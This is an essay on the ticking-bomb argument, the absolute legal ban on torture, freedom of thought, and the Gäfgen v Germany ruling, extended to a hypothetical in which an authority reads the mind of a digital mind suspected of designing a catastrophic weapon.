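# Ticking-Bomb Arguments, the Absolute Ban on Torture, and Reading Minds to Prevent Catastrophe

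## Absolute rights, the ticking-bomb case and its mind-reading version

An authority suspects that a digital mind, meaning a mind that runs on a computer, is designing a weapon that could kill everyone. The authority can read the suspect's thoughts directly from the computation that produces them, without the suspect's consent and without causing it pain. Is it morally permissible for the authority to read them?

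Lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades over the similar question of whether the state may torture a human prisoner when only torture would prevent a massacre. International law forbids this even in emergencies, and the best-known argument for an exception is the ticking-bomb argument. The law also protects unspoken thought in similarly unconditional terms, so anyone who would let the authority read the suspect's mind faces much the same opposition as someone who would allow torture, although mind-reading, unlike torture, does not hurt. How much that difference matters depends partly on what kind of right is at stake.

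### Absolute, qualified and non-derogable rights

Qualified rights are rights that the state may limit by law where the limit is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. The right to privacy is an example. Article 8 of the Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms* (1950), known as the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), guarantees respect for private life, home and correspondence, but permits interference that has a basis in law and is "necessary in a democratic society" for purposes such as national security and the prevention of crime. For example, police who tap a suspect's telephone under a proper warrant interfere with his privacy without violating his right to it.

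No competing interest, however weighty, can lawfully override an absolute right. The right not to be tortured is absolute, so a court that finds torture does not consider how many lives the torturer hoped to save.

A non-derogable right is one that a government may not suspend even in a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation. In such an emergency, both the ECHR and the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), or ICCPR, allow governments to derogate from, or suspend, some of their obligations as far as the emergency strictly requires. The right to life is an example of a non-derogable right. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the ICCPR and explains its interpretation of the treaty in general comments, describes it in *General comment No. 36* (2019) as "the supreme right from which no derogation is permitted".

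Yet the right to life is not absolute. Article 6 of the United Nations Covenant forbids only *arbitrary* killing, and Article 2 of the ECHR accepts deaths that result from force "no more than absolutely necessary" to defend someone against unlawful violence. A police officer who shoots a gunman to save the hostages may have acted within the law on the right to life. If the same officer tortures the gunman's accomplice, she has broken the law on torture, even if she did it to save the same hostages.

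A derogation suspends an obligation during an emergency, while a limitation is a restriction that the right's own terms allow at any time. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) illustrates the difference with religious freedom. No state may derogate from the Covenant's article on religious freedom, but a state may restrict public worship on grounds such as safety or health, whether or not there is an emergency.

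### The ban on torture and the protection of inner thought

Article 3 of the ECHR bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment without exception, and Article 15 keeps that ban in force in wartime. Article 7 of the ICCPR adds a ban on medical or scientific experiments without the subject's free consent. The UN Human Rights Committee wrote in its general comment on Article 7 that the text "allows of no limitation" and stays in force through any public emergency. The most detailed treaty on the subject is the United Nations' *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* (1984). It defines torture as severe physical or mental pain or suffering that someone intentionally inflicts for a purpose such as obtaining information, when an official does it, orders it or acquiesces in it. Article 2 rules out war, the threat of war, "any other public emergency"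 and superior orders as justifications. The UN Committee against Torture, which monitors this treaty, calls the prohibition absolute and non-derogable. The European Court of Human Rights applied the ECHR's ban to a police threat of torture in *Gäfgen v Germany*.

Lawyers use the term *forum internum* for thought, conscience and belief, as distinct from their outward expression. Article 18 of the ICCPR and Article 9 of the ECHR guarantee freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and both allow limits only on the freedom to *manifest* a religion or belief. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 22* concludes that Article 18 permits no "limitations whatsoever" on freedom of thought. In *Rethinking the Right to Freedom of Thought*, Ligthart, Bublitz and colleagues (2022) divide the protection into three parts. Nobody may force a person to reveal her thoughts, punish her for them,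 or impermissibly alter them. The first part looks like a ban on mind reading, but they warn against assuming that the absolute right covers every case, because the qualified right to privacy also protects mental content.

The two European articles offer different protection in emergencies. Article 15 of the Council of Europe convention lists the ban on torture among the rights that no state may suspend, but it omits freedom of thought. Taken alone, the convention would let a government suspend its duty to respect inner thought in an emergency that threatened the life of the nation. Other law closes most of that gap, because any suspension under Article 15 must be consistent with the state's other international obligations, and the ICCPR bars the states that have joined it from suspending freedom of thought.

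The UN Human Rights Committee's comment on emergencies gives different reasons for putting the torture ban and freedom of thought on the non-derogable list. It lists the torture ban partly because the ban is a peremptory norm, a rule of international law that binds states whatever their treaties provide. It lists freedom of thought because "it can never become necessary" to suspend that right in an emergency. The committee's claim is understandable, since the drafting history of Article 18, as Ligthart and colleagues point out, is almost entirely about religion, and it is hard to imagine a flood or an invasion that a government could meet only by interfering with what people privately believe. The case of the digital weapon-designer is an attempt at a counterexample, because a government might need to read a mind to find a plan for a weapon.

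### The ticking-bomb case

In a ticking-bomb case, a terrorist has hidden a bomb in a crowded city, the police have caught him, and he refuses to say where it is. The author of the case then stipulates the following:

1. The attack is real and imminent.
2. The captive is the right person and knows the answer.
3. Torture will extract the answer in time.
4. Nothing else will.
5. The act will not be repeated.

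Each stipulation removes an objection that would arise in a real police station. Officers might have the wrong man. The right man might lie, since he has to hold out only until the explosion. Ordinary questioning might work better. Officials who made an exception once might make it again, so the harm done to save this city would include the harm to everyone they tortured later. The only question left is the moral one of whether the prohibition holds even when breaking it is certain to save many lives and certain to lead to nothing worse.

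People disagree about whether these stipulations are fair. In the discussion under Opinio Juris' *Is Torture Always Wrong?*, the law professor Roger Alford defends such hypotheticals as a way to test a theory at its limits, whether or not the situation could ever occur. One of his readers objects that the best argument for an absolute rule is often uncertainty about what breaking it would achieve. On that view, anyone who uses the hypothetical to challenge the rule has already assumed away the main reason for it.

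The hypothetical goes back to Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, the theory that acts are right insofar as they increase total happiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still treats his 1804 version, which has no bomb, as the classic utilitarian justification of torture. In a manuscript called "Means of extraction for extraordinary occasions", Bentham imagined that criminals were torturing a hundred innocent people at a secret place, and that the authorities held one man who could reveal where. He thought the authorities should torture the man. Bentham had also defended torture in the late 1770s, but the later text adds the lopsided numbers, the shortage of time, a check on the captive's answer (the rescuers find the hundred or they do not), and a motive of rescue instead of punishment.

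Bentham never published the manuscript. W. L. and P. E. Twining made his writings on torture public in 1973, printing three sentences of the 1804 text in a footnote. By then Jean Lartéguy's novel *Les Centurions* (1960), set during the Algerian War, had made the bomb version popular. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the American lawyer Alan Dershowitz cited Bentham's sentences to argue that judges should be able to issue torture warrants. Just Security's *The Méndez Principles* argues that much of the case for harsh interrogation since then has rested on "little more than a footnote".

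The argument's thin pedigree does not make it weak. Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher who believes that torture is always wrong, explains in the piece that Alford discusses why Bentham's version is so awkward for absolutists like himself. Bentham accepts the absolutist's description of how terrible torture is, but uses it to argue for one act of torture that would prevent a hundred others. Anyone who forbids torture *because* it is so terrible then has to explain why that one act is still forbidden.

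### The mind-reading case beside it

Another reader of Opinio Juris predicted that brain imaging would one day let interrogators take what they wanted from a suspect without "such primitive methods", and that this would "at the very least, change the argument". The table shows what changes when the suspect is a digital mind and the method is mind inspection, in which an authority reads a mind to detect or prevent serious harm.

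| | Ticking-bomb case | Mind-reading case | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | A planted bomb will soon kill many people | A weapon still in design could kill everyone | Changes: far higher stakes, no known deadline |
| Suspect | The right person, who knows the answer | A mind under suspicion, possibly innocent | Changes: the reading is also the test of guilt |
| Method | Torture extracts the answer in time | Reading finds the design in time | Carries over, but now depends on the accuracy of the reading |
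| Alternatives | Nothing else will work | Nothing else will work | Carries over, but must also exclude pausing or isolating the mind |
| Repetition | The act happens once | Other minds could pose the same threat | Changes: a single reading is hard to assume |
| Harm to the suspect | Severe pain | No pain | Changes |

Painless mind-reading falls outside the definition of torture in the United Nations torture convention, unless it causes severe mental suffering. It may still count as degrading treatment, which the ECHR and the ICCPR forbid just as strictly. Torture works through the suspect's will, because the interrogator hurts him until he chooses to talk, and he can still refuse or lie. Mind-reading bypasses his will, which some people will find gentler and others more sinister.

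The change in what the authority knows may matter more. In the usual ticking-bomb case, the authority knows the captive is guilty and lacks only the bomb's location, whereas in the mind-reading case it does not yet know that there is a weapon. If the suspicion is mistaken, the suspect is a false positive, an innocent mind wrongly flagged as dangerous, and the authority will have read that mind by the time it finds out. In this respect the mind-reading case is closer to Bentham's than to the modern one, because Bentham required only suspicion strong enough to justify an arrest for felony. A defender of mind inspection could stipulate certainty instead, but an authority that already knew the mind was building the weapon would have less need to look inside it.

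The authority might be able to stop the mind instead. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets police detain a person when this is "reasonably considered necessary to prevent his committing an offence", and for a digital mind detention could mean pausing it or cutting its connections. To claim that nothing else will work, the authority would need a reason to think that stopping the mind would not be enough. For example, the design may already have gone to an accomplice, or copies of the mind may be running beyond the authority's reach.

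The promise not to repeat the act is the hardest stipulation to apply to mind-reading, because a painless inspection would presumably be easy to repeat, and every mind clever enough to design such a weapon would be a candidate for it. Bentham did not make this promise even for torture, since he thought situations close to his example arose "but too frequently" in military practice.

The stakes, however, strengthen the argument for mind-reading. Bentham considered torturing one man to save a hundred others from torture, while invading the privacy of one mind might prevent an existential catastrophe, an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its future potential. If numbers can ever justify overriding a right, the justification is strongest here, because no threat could affect more people.

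All of this assumes that the digital mind has rights to override, an assumption that present law does little to support. Article 6 of the United Nations Covenant protects "every human being", and the preamble derives all the treaty's rights from "the inherent dignity of the human person", although the articles on torture and thought use the broader words "no one" and "everyone". The working assumption is therefore a moral one, that the digital mind has moral status and is entitled to the same protections as a human suspect. Without it, inspecting the digital mind would be no more problematic than searching a hard drive.

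In the mind-reading version, the disagreement comes down to three questions. The first is what makes torture wrong. If it is the agony, the objection doesn't apply to a painless reading. If it is turning a person's own mind into an instrument against him, reading may be a purer example of that wrong than torture. The second question is whether anyone could know before the reading that the emergency was real. The third is whether officials who were granted an exception for such an emergency would use it only then.

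## What the European Court decided in Gäfgen v Germany

In October 2002 the Frankfurt police were holding a man who knew where a kidnapped boy was but would not tell them, and a senior officer ordered a detective to threaten him with torture. Smet (2020), in *Gäfgen v. Germany*, calls this the closest real-life case to the ticking bomb, though he notes that others contest the comparison. The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights, a panel of seventeen judges that hears the court's most important cases, gave the leading ruling on it in *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010).

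### The kidnapping and the threat

Magnus Gäfgen, a law student, lured Jakob von Metzler, the eleven-year-old son of a banking family, into his flat on 27 September and suffocated him. He left a ransom note at the parents' home demanding one million euros, then hid the body under a jetty at a pond near Birstein, about an hour's drive away. Police watched him collect the ransom in the early hours of 30 September and arrested him that afternoon at Frankfurt airport. In his flat they found half the money and a note about planning the crime. Gäfgen hinted that another kidnapper had the boy. Later that night, after half an hour with a lawyer, he named two people who he said had hidden the boy in a hut by a lake.

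Daschner, the deputy chief of the Frankfurt police, ordered his officers to use force against Gäfgen that evening and twice more the next morning. Each time his heads of department resisted. They proposed further questioning and a confrontation between Gäfgen and the boy's family. Daschner then turned to a detective named Ennigkeit, who told Gäfgen that a specially trained officer was on his way by helicopter to inflict intolerable pain that would leave no marks.

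Daschner meant to carry out the threat if he had to. A police doctor had agreed to supervise, and Daschner had told another officer to obtain a "truth serum", a drug supposed to make a person talk. Gäfgen gave in after about ten minutes and told Ennigkeit where the body was. He later alleged that Ennigkeit had also hit him and threatened him with sexual abuse, but the European Court of Human Rights did not find those claims proven beyond reasonable doubt.

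The police had the right man, as the ticking-bomb case requires, and the threat produced a true answer within minutes. That is awkward for anyone who opposes torture on the ground that it never works. But the ticking-bomb case also stipulates that the victim can still be saved and that nothing else will work, and Daschner was guessing at both. The boy was already dead. Daschner did not know this, but he had doubts, and he wrote in a note for the police file that day that the boy's life had been in great danger, if he was still alive at all. His senior officers also still had something else they wanted to try.

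### The trial of the police officers

The Frankfurt Regional Court convicted both officers in December 2004, Ennigkeit of coercion in the course of his duties and Daschner of inciting him to it. It rejected the necessity defence, which excuses or justifies an unlawful act done to avert a greater harm. For example, a driver who runs a red light to get a dying passenger to hospital can argue that a life matters more than a traffic rule.

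The Regional Court refused to make such a comparison for a threat of torture. The threat violated Gäfgen's human dignity, which Article 1 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, declares inviolable. The court held that this protection allows no exceptions and no balancing of interests, so it made no difference how much the officers hoped to achieve.

In sentencing the officers, the court counted in their favour that their sole concern was to save the boy's life, that they were exhausted and under extreme pressure, and that Daschner had openly recorded his order the same day. Against them, it noted that Daschner had first ordered force the evening before, so he had not acted on the spur of the moment, and that both men had put Gäfgen's murder conviction at risk. The court cautioned them and imposed suspended fines of €3,600 on Ennigkeit (60 daily payments of €60) and €10,800 on Daschner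 (90 of €120), which each man would have to pay only if he offended again during his probation. Daschner later became head of the police headquarters for technology, logistics and administration.

*The Protection of Human Dignity in Interrogations* compares this ruling with one by Israel's High Court of Justice and concludes that Israel excuses the individual interrogator, while Germany greatly reduces his punishment. The German approach at least records that he committed a crime. But an officer who expects a fine he will never have to pay could reasonably conclude that the ban has an unofficial exception, a possibility that troubled the judges in Strasbourg.

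### Why the rescue motive did not matter

By the time the case reached Strasbourg, the German government had accepted that the threat breached Article 3 of the European Convention, the ban on torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. It argued that Germany had put the breach right by convicting the officers and excluding Gäfgen's early confessions from his trial. A chamber of the court agreed in 2008, by six votes to one, and Gäfgen asked the larger Grand Chamber to review the case.

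The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the officers had acted to save a child's life, but held that this made no legal difference. The ban on ill-treatment applies whatever the person subjected to it has done and whatever the authorities hope to achieve. Officials may not inflict such treatment "even in circumstances where the life of an individual is at risk", nor in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. Because the judges ruled out any balancing of interests, they had no reason to ask how likely it was that the boy was alive.

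The court still had to decide how serious the treatment was. It said that a threat of torture can itself be torture, because the fear of physical torture may be a form of mental torture. The officers had deliberately threatened a handcuffed prisoner and caused him considerable fear and anguish. But the interrogation under threat had lasted about ten minutes, and Gäfgen had produced no medical evidence of lasting psychological harm. After comparing the case with others in which it had found torture, the court classified the threat as inhuman treatment, which Article 3 also forbids. In *Gäfgen before the European Court of Human Rights*, Oette objects to the court's reliance on the lack of evidence of long-term harm. He took part in the case for the Redress Trust, a human rights organisation that had argued for a broad reading of the ban.

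Motive has some relevance under Article 3. When the court decides whether treatment is severe enough to fall within the ban, it considers factors including the purpose of the treatment, the motivation behind it and any atmosphere of heightened tension. A good motive cannot justify inhuman treatment, but it might in principle affect whether a court classes the treatment as inhuman. Daschner's motive did not take his threats outside the ban, because they were clearly severe enough.

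The judges also found Germany's response inadequate. They described the fines as "almost token", manifestly disproportionate to the breach of a core right, and too light to deter officers in future difficult situations. Under the court's case law, a state should suspend officials while it investigates them for ill-treatment and dismiss them if they are convicted, so Daschner's later appointment raised strong doubts about how seriously the authorities had taken the matter. Gäfgen's claim for compensation had been pending in the German courts for more than three years. The Grand Chamber held by eleven votes to six that he was still a victim of a violation of Article 3.

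All seventeen judges agreed that the threat was unlawful, but they disagreed about what a state must do after its officers have made one. Judge Casadevall, writing for the six dissenters, agreed that the threat was inhuman and degrading but thought Germany had done enough by admitting the breach and convicting the officers. He asked how severe the officers' punishment would have to be before the majority stopped regarding Gäfgen as a victim. Three judges in the majority, Tulkens, Ziemele and Bianku, also doubted the majority's reasoning. They pointed to research suggesting that heavier sentences have only a limited deterrent effect, and said the proper remedy would have been to exclude the evidence obtained through the threat from Gäfgen's trial.

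Because Gäfgen wanted a retrial, he did not ask the Grand Chamber for damages. The court awarded him only €1,723.40 towards his costs. In 2011 the Frankfurt Regional Court ordered the state of Hesse to pay him €3,000 in compensation for the threat.

### The evidence from the pond

Gäfgen's hope of a retrial depended on Article 6 of the Convention, which guarantees a fair trial. After the threat, he had led the police to the body while they filmed him. They found his car's tracks near the pond. He then showed them where he had left the boy's clothes and backpack and the typewriter he had used for the ransom note. He argued that a trial could not be fair if the court admitted such evidence.

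The German trial court had excluded everything Gäfgen said to investigators after the threat, including confessions he made days and months later. It believed the threat still affected him because nobody had told him that his first confession was unusable. But it admitted the physical evidence. It weighed the threat of violence against the murder of a child and decided that excluding the body and the autopsy would be disproportionate. Gäfgen confessed to the killing on the second day of the trial, and at the end he admitted that he had intended it from the start. The court convicted him of murder in July 2003 and sentenced him to life imprisonment.

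In earlier cases, the European Court of Human Rights had settled most of the law on such evidence, but not how courts should handle physical evidence obtained through inhuman treatment short of torture. It answered that question in Gäfgen, and the table shows the resulting rule.

| How the state obtained the evidence | Using a confession | Using physical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Torture | Trial always unfair | Trial always unfair |
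| Inhuman treatment short of torture | Trial always unfair | Trial unfair if the breach affected the conviction or sentence |

Under the case law, a finding that the threat was torture would probably have made the trial unfair as soon as the German court relied on the body or the tyre tracks to prove guilt. Because the Grand Chamber classified the threat as inhuman treatment instead, it could ask whether the evidence had made any difference.

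The Grand Chamber found the trial fair by eleven votes to six, concluding that there was a "break in the causal chain" between the threat and the conviction. The German trial court had based its findings on Gäfgen's confession in the courtroom, and had used the body and the tyre tracks only to check that the confession was true. Before he confessed, the court had told him that he could stay silent and that his earlier statements would not be used as evidence, and he said that he was confessing out of remorse. The confession also proved his intention to kill, which the tyre tracks could not. Other evidence, such as the ransom money and the police surveillance, did not come from the threat.

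Six other judges dissented on this point. They noted that Gäfgen first confessed immediately after he failed to get the evidence excluded, and confessed fully only after the court had heard all of it. The prosecution had argued that the confession "was worth nothing", because he had only admitted what the evidence already proved. The dissenters asked why the evidence should be admitted if it could have no bearing on the outcome. They also worried that the same reasoning could be applied to torture, since a torture victim might also confess at trial and a court could then find a break in the causal chain from the torture to the conviction. In their view, admitting any evidence obtained through a breach of Article 3 weakens the article's protection and suggests ambivalence about how far it extends.

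The dissenters are persuasive about what happened in the courtroom. A defendant who knows the judges will see the body and the autopsy report probably does not choose his plea as freely as one who knows they will not. Oette suspects that the majority wanted to avoid antagonising Germany, since a violation of Article 6 would have meant a retrial, but he offers no proof and was arguing for the other side. No judge dissented on both articles, so only five of the seventeen supported the outcome on both.

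The dissenters also argued that strictly excluding tainted evidence would remove the incentive to mistreat suspects. That is plausible for a detective who wants a conviction, but Daschner wanted to find a living child, and he acted even though he was putting the murder case at risk. An official who reads a mind to find a weapon would be in a similar position, because the information would be just as useful to her if no court ever heard it. The threat of punishment would deter her more than a rule of evidence, so the suspended fines are a more serious weakness in the German response than they may first appear.

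### Dignity against dignity

Years before the kidnapping, the Heidelberg law professor Winfried Brugger had argued that the German state might be allowed to torture in exceptional cases. He first wrote on the question in 1996. *May Government Ever Use Torture?* (Brugger, 2000) considers a hypothetical criminal whom the authorities could torture to prevent harm to other citizens, and examines how international law, German constitutional law and German police law might apply. Brugger also defended his position in a public debate with another law professor, Bernhard Schlink, published as *Darf der Staat foltern?* ("May the State Torture?", 2002).

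Brugger's argument depends on two duties in Article 1 of the Basic Law, which declares human dignity inviolable and requires all state authorities "to respect and protect it". A state that tortures a kidnapper fails to respect his dignity, but it arguably fails to protect his victim's dignity if it leaves her to die when it could have made him talk. If dignity is at stake on both sides, the police cannot work out what to do from its inviolability alone. Brugger thought that in extreme cases the state could put the innocent victim first.

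A similar argument can be made under the European Convention. According to Smet, the legal scholar Steven Greer argued in 2011 that the Frankfurt police had faced two competing instances of the same absolute right, and concluded that the ban on torture was only "virtually absolute". Smet replied that the boy's claim came under the right to life, so the conflict would be between two different rights. That reply keeps the torture ban from conflicting with itself, but it would hardly satisfy Brugger, because the boy would die whichever right his claim came under.

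Natasa Mavronicola answered that Greer had overlooked the difference between negative obligations, which are duties to refrain, and positive obligations, which are duties to protect. The state can always comply with its duty not to torture anyone. But no police force can prevent every murder, so the state's duty to protect people from criminals has to be understood as a duty to do what it lawfully can. On this view, Daschner never faced a real conflict of duties, because he owed the boy every lawful effort and torturing Gäfgen was not lawful. The European Court of Human Rights likewise said that the Convention requires states to safeguard life but does not oblige them to do so by inhuman treatment.

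Brugger could object that this assumes what it is meant to prove. The Basic Law mentions respect and protection in the same sentence, without ranking them. Dignity alone also cannot explain why the torture ban is especially strict. Bielefeldt (2004), in *Das Folterverbot im Rechtsstaat*, a German defence of the ban, says that the ban protects human dignity, as every other human right does. Many of those other rights give way when enough is at stake.

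### The hijacked aircraft

A case about hijacked passenger planes was a harder test of the distinction between refraining and protecting. After the attacks of September 11, Germany passed an Aviation Security Act that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down an aircraft if someone was about to use it to kill people and there was no other way to stop it. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) struck the provision down.

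The court accepted that the state has a duty to protect the people on the ground, and that there may be only one effective way to fulfil it. But the state may use "only means that are compatible with the Constitution", and deliberately killing innocent passengers is not compatible, because it would treat them as mere objects in an operation to save other people.

The court held that human life and dignity have the same protection however long a person has left to live, so it made no difference that the passengers would probably die anyway. It called the idea that people who board a plane consent to being shot down "an entirely preposterous fiction", and it rejected the claim that hostages become part of the weapon. The judges also doubted that a minister could know enough. A pilots' association had told them that information about events on board is vague even in ideal weather, and that people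 can usually only guess at the hijackers' aims until the end.

The judgment supports the reply to Brugger more strongly than *Gäfgen* does. In Frankfurt, respecting the ban might have led to one death. In the plane case, the duty to refrain prevailed even though obeying it could lead to many more deaths than breaking it, and might let the passengers live only a few minutes longer.

The same judgment also gives Brugger's side its best reply. The court said that shooting down a plane with only hijackers on board does not violate their dignity. They chose to attack and can stop at any time, and holding them responsible for their own conduct treats them as persons. The court still struck down the whole provision, because the federal parliament had no power to pass it. As far as Daschner knew, Gäfgen had created a danger that he could end by speaking, which made him much more like a hijacker than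 a passenger. Brugger's side can therefore ask why the state may kill a hijacker to save people on the ground but may not hurt a kidnapper to save a child.

Germany's Basic Law allows parliament to limit the right to life by statute, but Article 104 flatly forbids the mental or physical ill-treatment of anyone in custody. This textual answer is incomplete as a moral one because it doesn't explain why a constitution should draw the line there. Smet recalls a lecture by Manfred Nowak, then the UN Special Rapporteur on Torture, that suggests a reason. Nowak asked his students which was torture, shooting a fleeing suspect in the leg or putting out a cigarette on the hand of a suspect in custody. The bullet may well do more damage, but the suspect in custody is completely in the officer's power. Nowak wanted his students to consider that the victim's powerlessness might matter at least as much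 as the severity of the injury.

A hijacker at the controls still has some power, and the air force only needs him to stop, whereas a prisoner in handcuffs has already stopped, and the interrogator wants to make him act for her. This difference may be enough to explain why torture is worse than shooting an attacker, but the explanation relies on a particular view of what makes torture wrong. The distinction between duties to refrain and duties to protect cannot explain this alone, because the duty not to kill is also a duty to refrain, and the law allows exceptions to it.

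### Mass threats and painless methods

The Frankfurt police thought that one life was at stake. The Strasbourg judges used language broad enough to cover threats to a city or a nation, and a court that followed them would probably forbid torture in those cases too, but nobody had asked them to apply the rule to such facts. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court was more cautious when it reviewed the Aviation Security Act. It declined to decide whether, as had been argued, citizens could have a duty to sacrifice their lives when this is the only way to save the community from an attack aimed at destroying it, because the Act dealt with crimes and accidents that did not threaten the existence of the state.

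The question the court left open covers a weapon that could kill everyone. But that question concerned the right to life, which German law already allows parliament to limit. Justifying an exception for ill-treating prisoners would require a further argument.

The court's remarks about mistaken suspicion are also relevant to a digital mind. The court was willing to let suspected attackers bear the risk of remaining uncertainty when only they were on board, partly because innocent people could easily clear themselves by turning away or landing. A digital mind under suspicion may have no similarly easy way to clear itself. The most obvious way would be to let the authority read it, which it has refused to do.

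The Frankfurt case came close to raising the question of whether painless methods breach Article 3, because Daschner had ordered a truth serum. But Gäfgen talked before anyone could give it to him, and the European Court of Human Rights treated the drug as one part of what he had to fear. It never considered whether the drug would have breached Article 3 without the threat of pain. Its finding of inhuman treatment relied on Gäfgen's fear and mental suffering, and reading his mind painlessly without his knowledge would have caused neither.

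But treatment can violate Article 3 without causing much pain. Smet reports that in *Bouyid v Belgium*, a later case, the court described a police officer's slap as a serious attack on the dignity of a person entirely under the officer's control. The court also counts treatment as degrading if it drives someone to act against his will or conscience. A truth drug might meet that test, but mind reading would bypass the person's will rather than drive him to act against it.

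German criminal procedure goes further than the European Court. Article 136a of the Code of Criminal Procedure forbids drugs, hypnosis and deception as well as ill-treatment, even if the suspect consents. It protects the suspect's freedom to make decisions and express his will, so a method can violate it without causing pain. Suppose Daschner had owned a scanner that could find the pond at Birstein in Gäfgen's memory without touching or frightening him. Gäfgen would still have been free to decide what to say, but staying silent would no longer have kept his secret. A German court might well have held that the scan treated him as a mere object and so violated his dignity, but neither the Frankfurt judges nor the Grand Chamber had to decide that question.

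## The case for a ban on torture without exceptions

The judges in Strasbourg could rely on a treaty, signed by Germany, that bans torture. Philosophers and legal scholars who want a ban without exceptions have to justify it themselves, and they have developed four main arguments. Some of these support the moral claim that torture is always wrong, while others support only the legal claim that the law should never permit it. The philosopher Jeff McMahan accepts only the legal claim, because he thinks torture could be morally right in rare cases.

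Moral absolutists also differ over how far the ban reaches. *In Defense of the Absolute Prohibition of Torture* (Mayerfeld 2008) describes three versions of the view. Some absolutists think torture is wrong in any possible world. Some think it is always wrong in this world and have no opinion about others. The most cautious admit that it might be permissible in cases so unlikely that they are not worth discussing. All of them oppose torture in any realistic case, but they might disagree about a threat to all of humanity, depending on how realistic they thought it was.

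### The hypothetical misleads

Henry Shue's 1978 article "Torture" shaped the modern philosophical debate. In "Torture in Dreamland" (2006), he argued that the ticking-bomb case is a poor guide to what anyone should really do because it is better than any real case. It idealises by adding good features that real cases lack, such as the interrogator's certainty that he has the right man. It also abstracts by leaving out bad features, such as the later victims of an interrogator who has learned to torture.

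Scheppele (2005), in *Hypothetical Torture in the “War on Terrorism”*, fills in what the hypothetical leaves out. She believes that torture is always wrong, but she argues here on what she calls sociological grounds, by comparing the imagined interrogator's situation with a real one's. She finds four differences:

- **Bureaucracy.** The imagined interrogator is alone with his conscience. A real one is a subordinate who follows procedures, so the decision is about what those procedures should allow.
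- **Catastrophe.** The imagined interrogator knows that a huge attack is imminent. A real one usually faces a vague threat and may be tempted to torture to find out whether there is a bomb at all.
- **Identity.** The imagined captive knows where the bomb is. A real member of al-Qaeda might know nothing about a particular plot, because the organisation kept its operations separate.
- **Truth.** The imagined captive gives a true answer. Real victims often say whatever they think will stop the pain.

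Her premise is that an intuition about an imaginary case applies to a real one only if the real case has the features that produced the intuition. Real cases lack those features, so someone can accept torturing the nuclear terrorist in Manhattan without accepting any actual interrogation policy.

The conditions are also much less likely to all hold than any one of them is to hold alone. *Unthinking the Ticking Bomb* (Luban, 2008) lists eight things that interrogators would have to know, including that the captive cannot mislead them until the bomb goes off and that evacuating the building would not save the same lives. Suppose, for illustration, that the eight conditions are independent and each has a 90 per cent chance of holding. The chance that all eight hold is then 0.9 to the eighth power, or about 43 per cent, so an interrogator who was fairly confident about every condition would more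 often than not be wrong about at least one.

Mayerfeld thinks one of the conditions, that the captive took part in the attack and is withholding the information, has to be fully certain. Otherwise the interrogator risks torturing an innocent person, and Mayerfeld considers any such risk unacceptable. He writes that he is fully certain that Helsinki lies north of Athens, but that investigators are rarely that certain of anyone's guilt. Even proof beyond reasonable doubt would not be enough, because courts that apply this standard still convict innocent people. He suspects that the hypothetical seems plausible because it comes from fiction, where the author can tell the audience who planted the bomb.

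One objection to this demand is that the state imprisons people, and police officers shoot them, without being certain. Mayerfeld replies that a standard good enough for prison is not good enough for torture. He may be right, but his reply assumes that torture is much worse than years in prison, so his demand for certainty depends on a separate account of what makes torture so bad.

Alford defends such hypotheticals as tests of a principle, which leads to a more general objection. If torture would be right in the imaginary case, however rare, then it is not wrong by its very nature. Shue conceded in 1978 that torture might be permissible in a case exactly like the hypothetical, though he warned that "artificial cases make bad ethics". *Heaven*, an essay in the *UCLA Law Review*, describes this kind of position as locking a theoretical door "with a practical key". People who hold this position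 admit that torture could be justified in principle, but argue that uncertainty and the danger of its spreading rule it out in practice.

Mayerfeld replies that practical grounds are enough to support an absolute ban. Someone who believes he is facing a ticking bomb is very probably mistaken, so a moral rule permitting torture in that situation would mostly permit it for people who were wrong. Luban considers four possible meanings of Shue's warning and settles on a different reply. He thinks it is important that some acts remain unthinkable, and that the hypothetical makes them easier to contemplate by turning a moral choice into a puzzle.

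Mayerfeld's reply is stronger than Luban's. Luban gives a reason not to dwell on the case, but someone facing it would still have to decide what to do. Neither reply shows that torture would be wrong if every stipulation held. Mayerfeld acknowledges that some readers will ask about millions of victims and complete certainty, but answers that such questions "leave reality far behind". The argument therefore supports a legal ban and a personal rule never to torture, but not the claim that torture is wrong in every possible case.

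### Torture is a practice

If ticking-bomb cases did sometimes occur, a government that wanted to be ready for them would need people who knew how to torture, superiors who could authorise them, and rules about when to do it. Shue writes that "torture is an institution", and Luban, in an earlier essay on liberalism and torture, urged readers to treat torture as a practice with a trained profession of torturers and lawyers to advise them, rather than as a desperate improvisation. The argument for an absolute ban adds that no workable rule could confine this practice to genuine emergencies, and that the harm it would do outside them is too great to accept.

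Mayerfeld argues that torture would spread because trained torturers want to use their skills, their colleagues and political superiors press them for results, and each permitted case becomes a precedent for a weaker one. He cites an estimate by the political scientist Darius Rejali that French forces in the Battle of Algiers tortured at least fifteen innocent people for every member of the FLN, the Algerian independence movement they were fighting.

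Scheppele tests the premise about rules by trying to write one. She could write a rule that permits torture only when an interrogator in Manhattan faces a proven terrorist who has set the timer on a nuclear bomb. But covering every similar emergency would take thousands of such rules, and the list would never be complete. The alternative is to let interrogators ask for permission case by case, as under Dershowitz's proposed torture warrants. If an interrogator applies early, the judge has time to investigate, but the threat is not yet imminent and there may still be other ways to stop it. If he waits until the last hour, the judge has to take his word for almost everything.

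Even Daschner's improvised plan to torture one man involved a doctor, another officer and the heads of department who objected. His case may look like a counterexample because he needed only a detective, a threat and ten minutes, but the threat worked before he had to carry it out.

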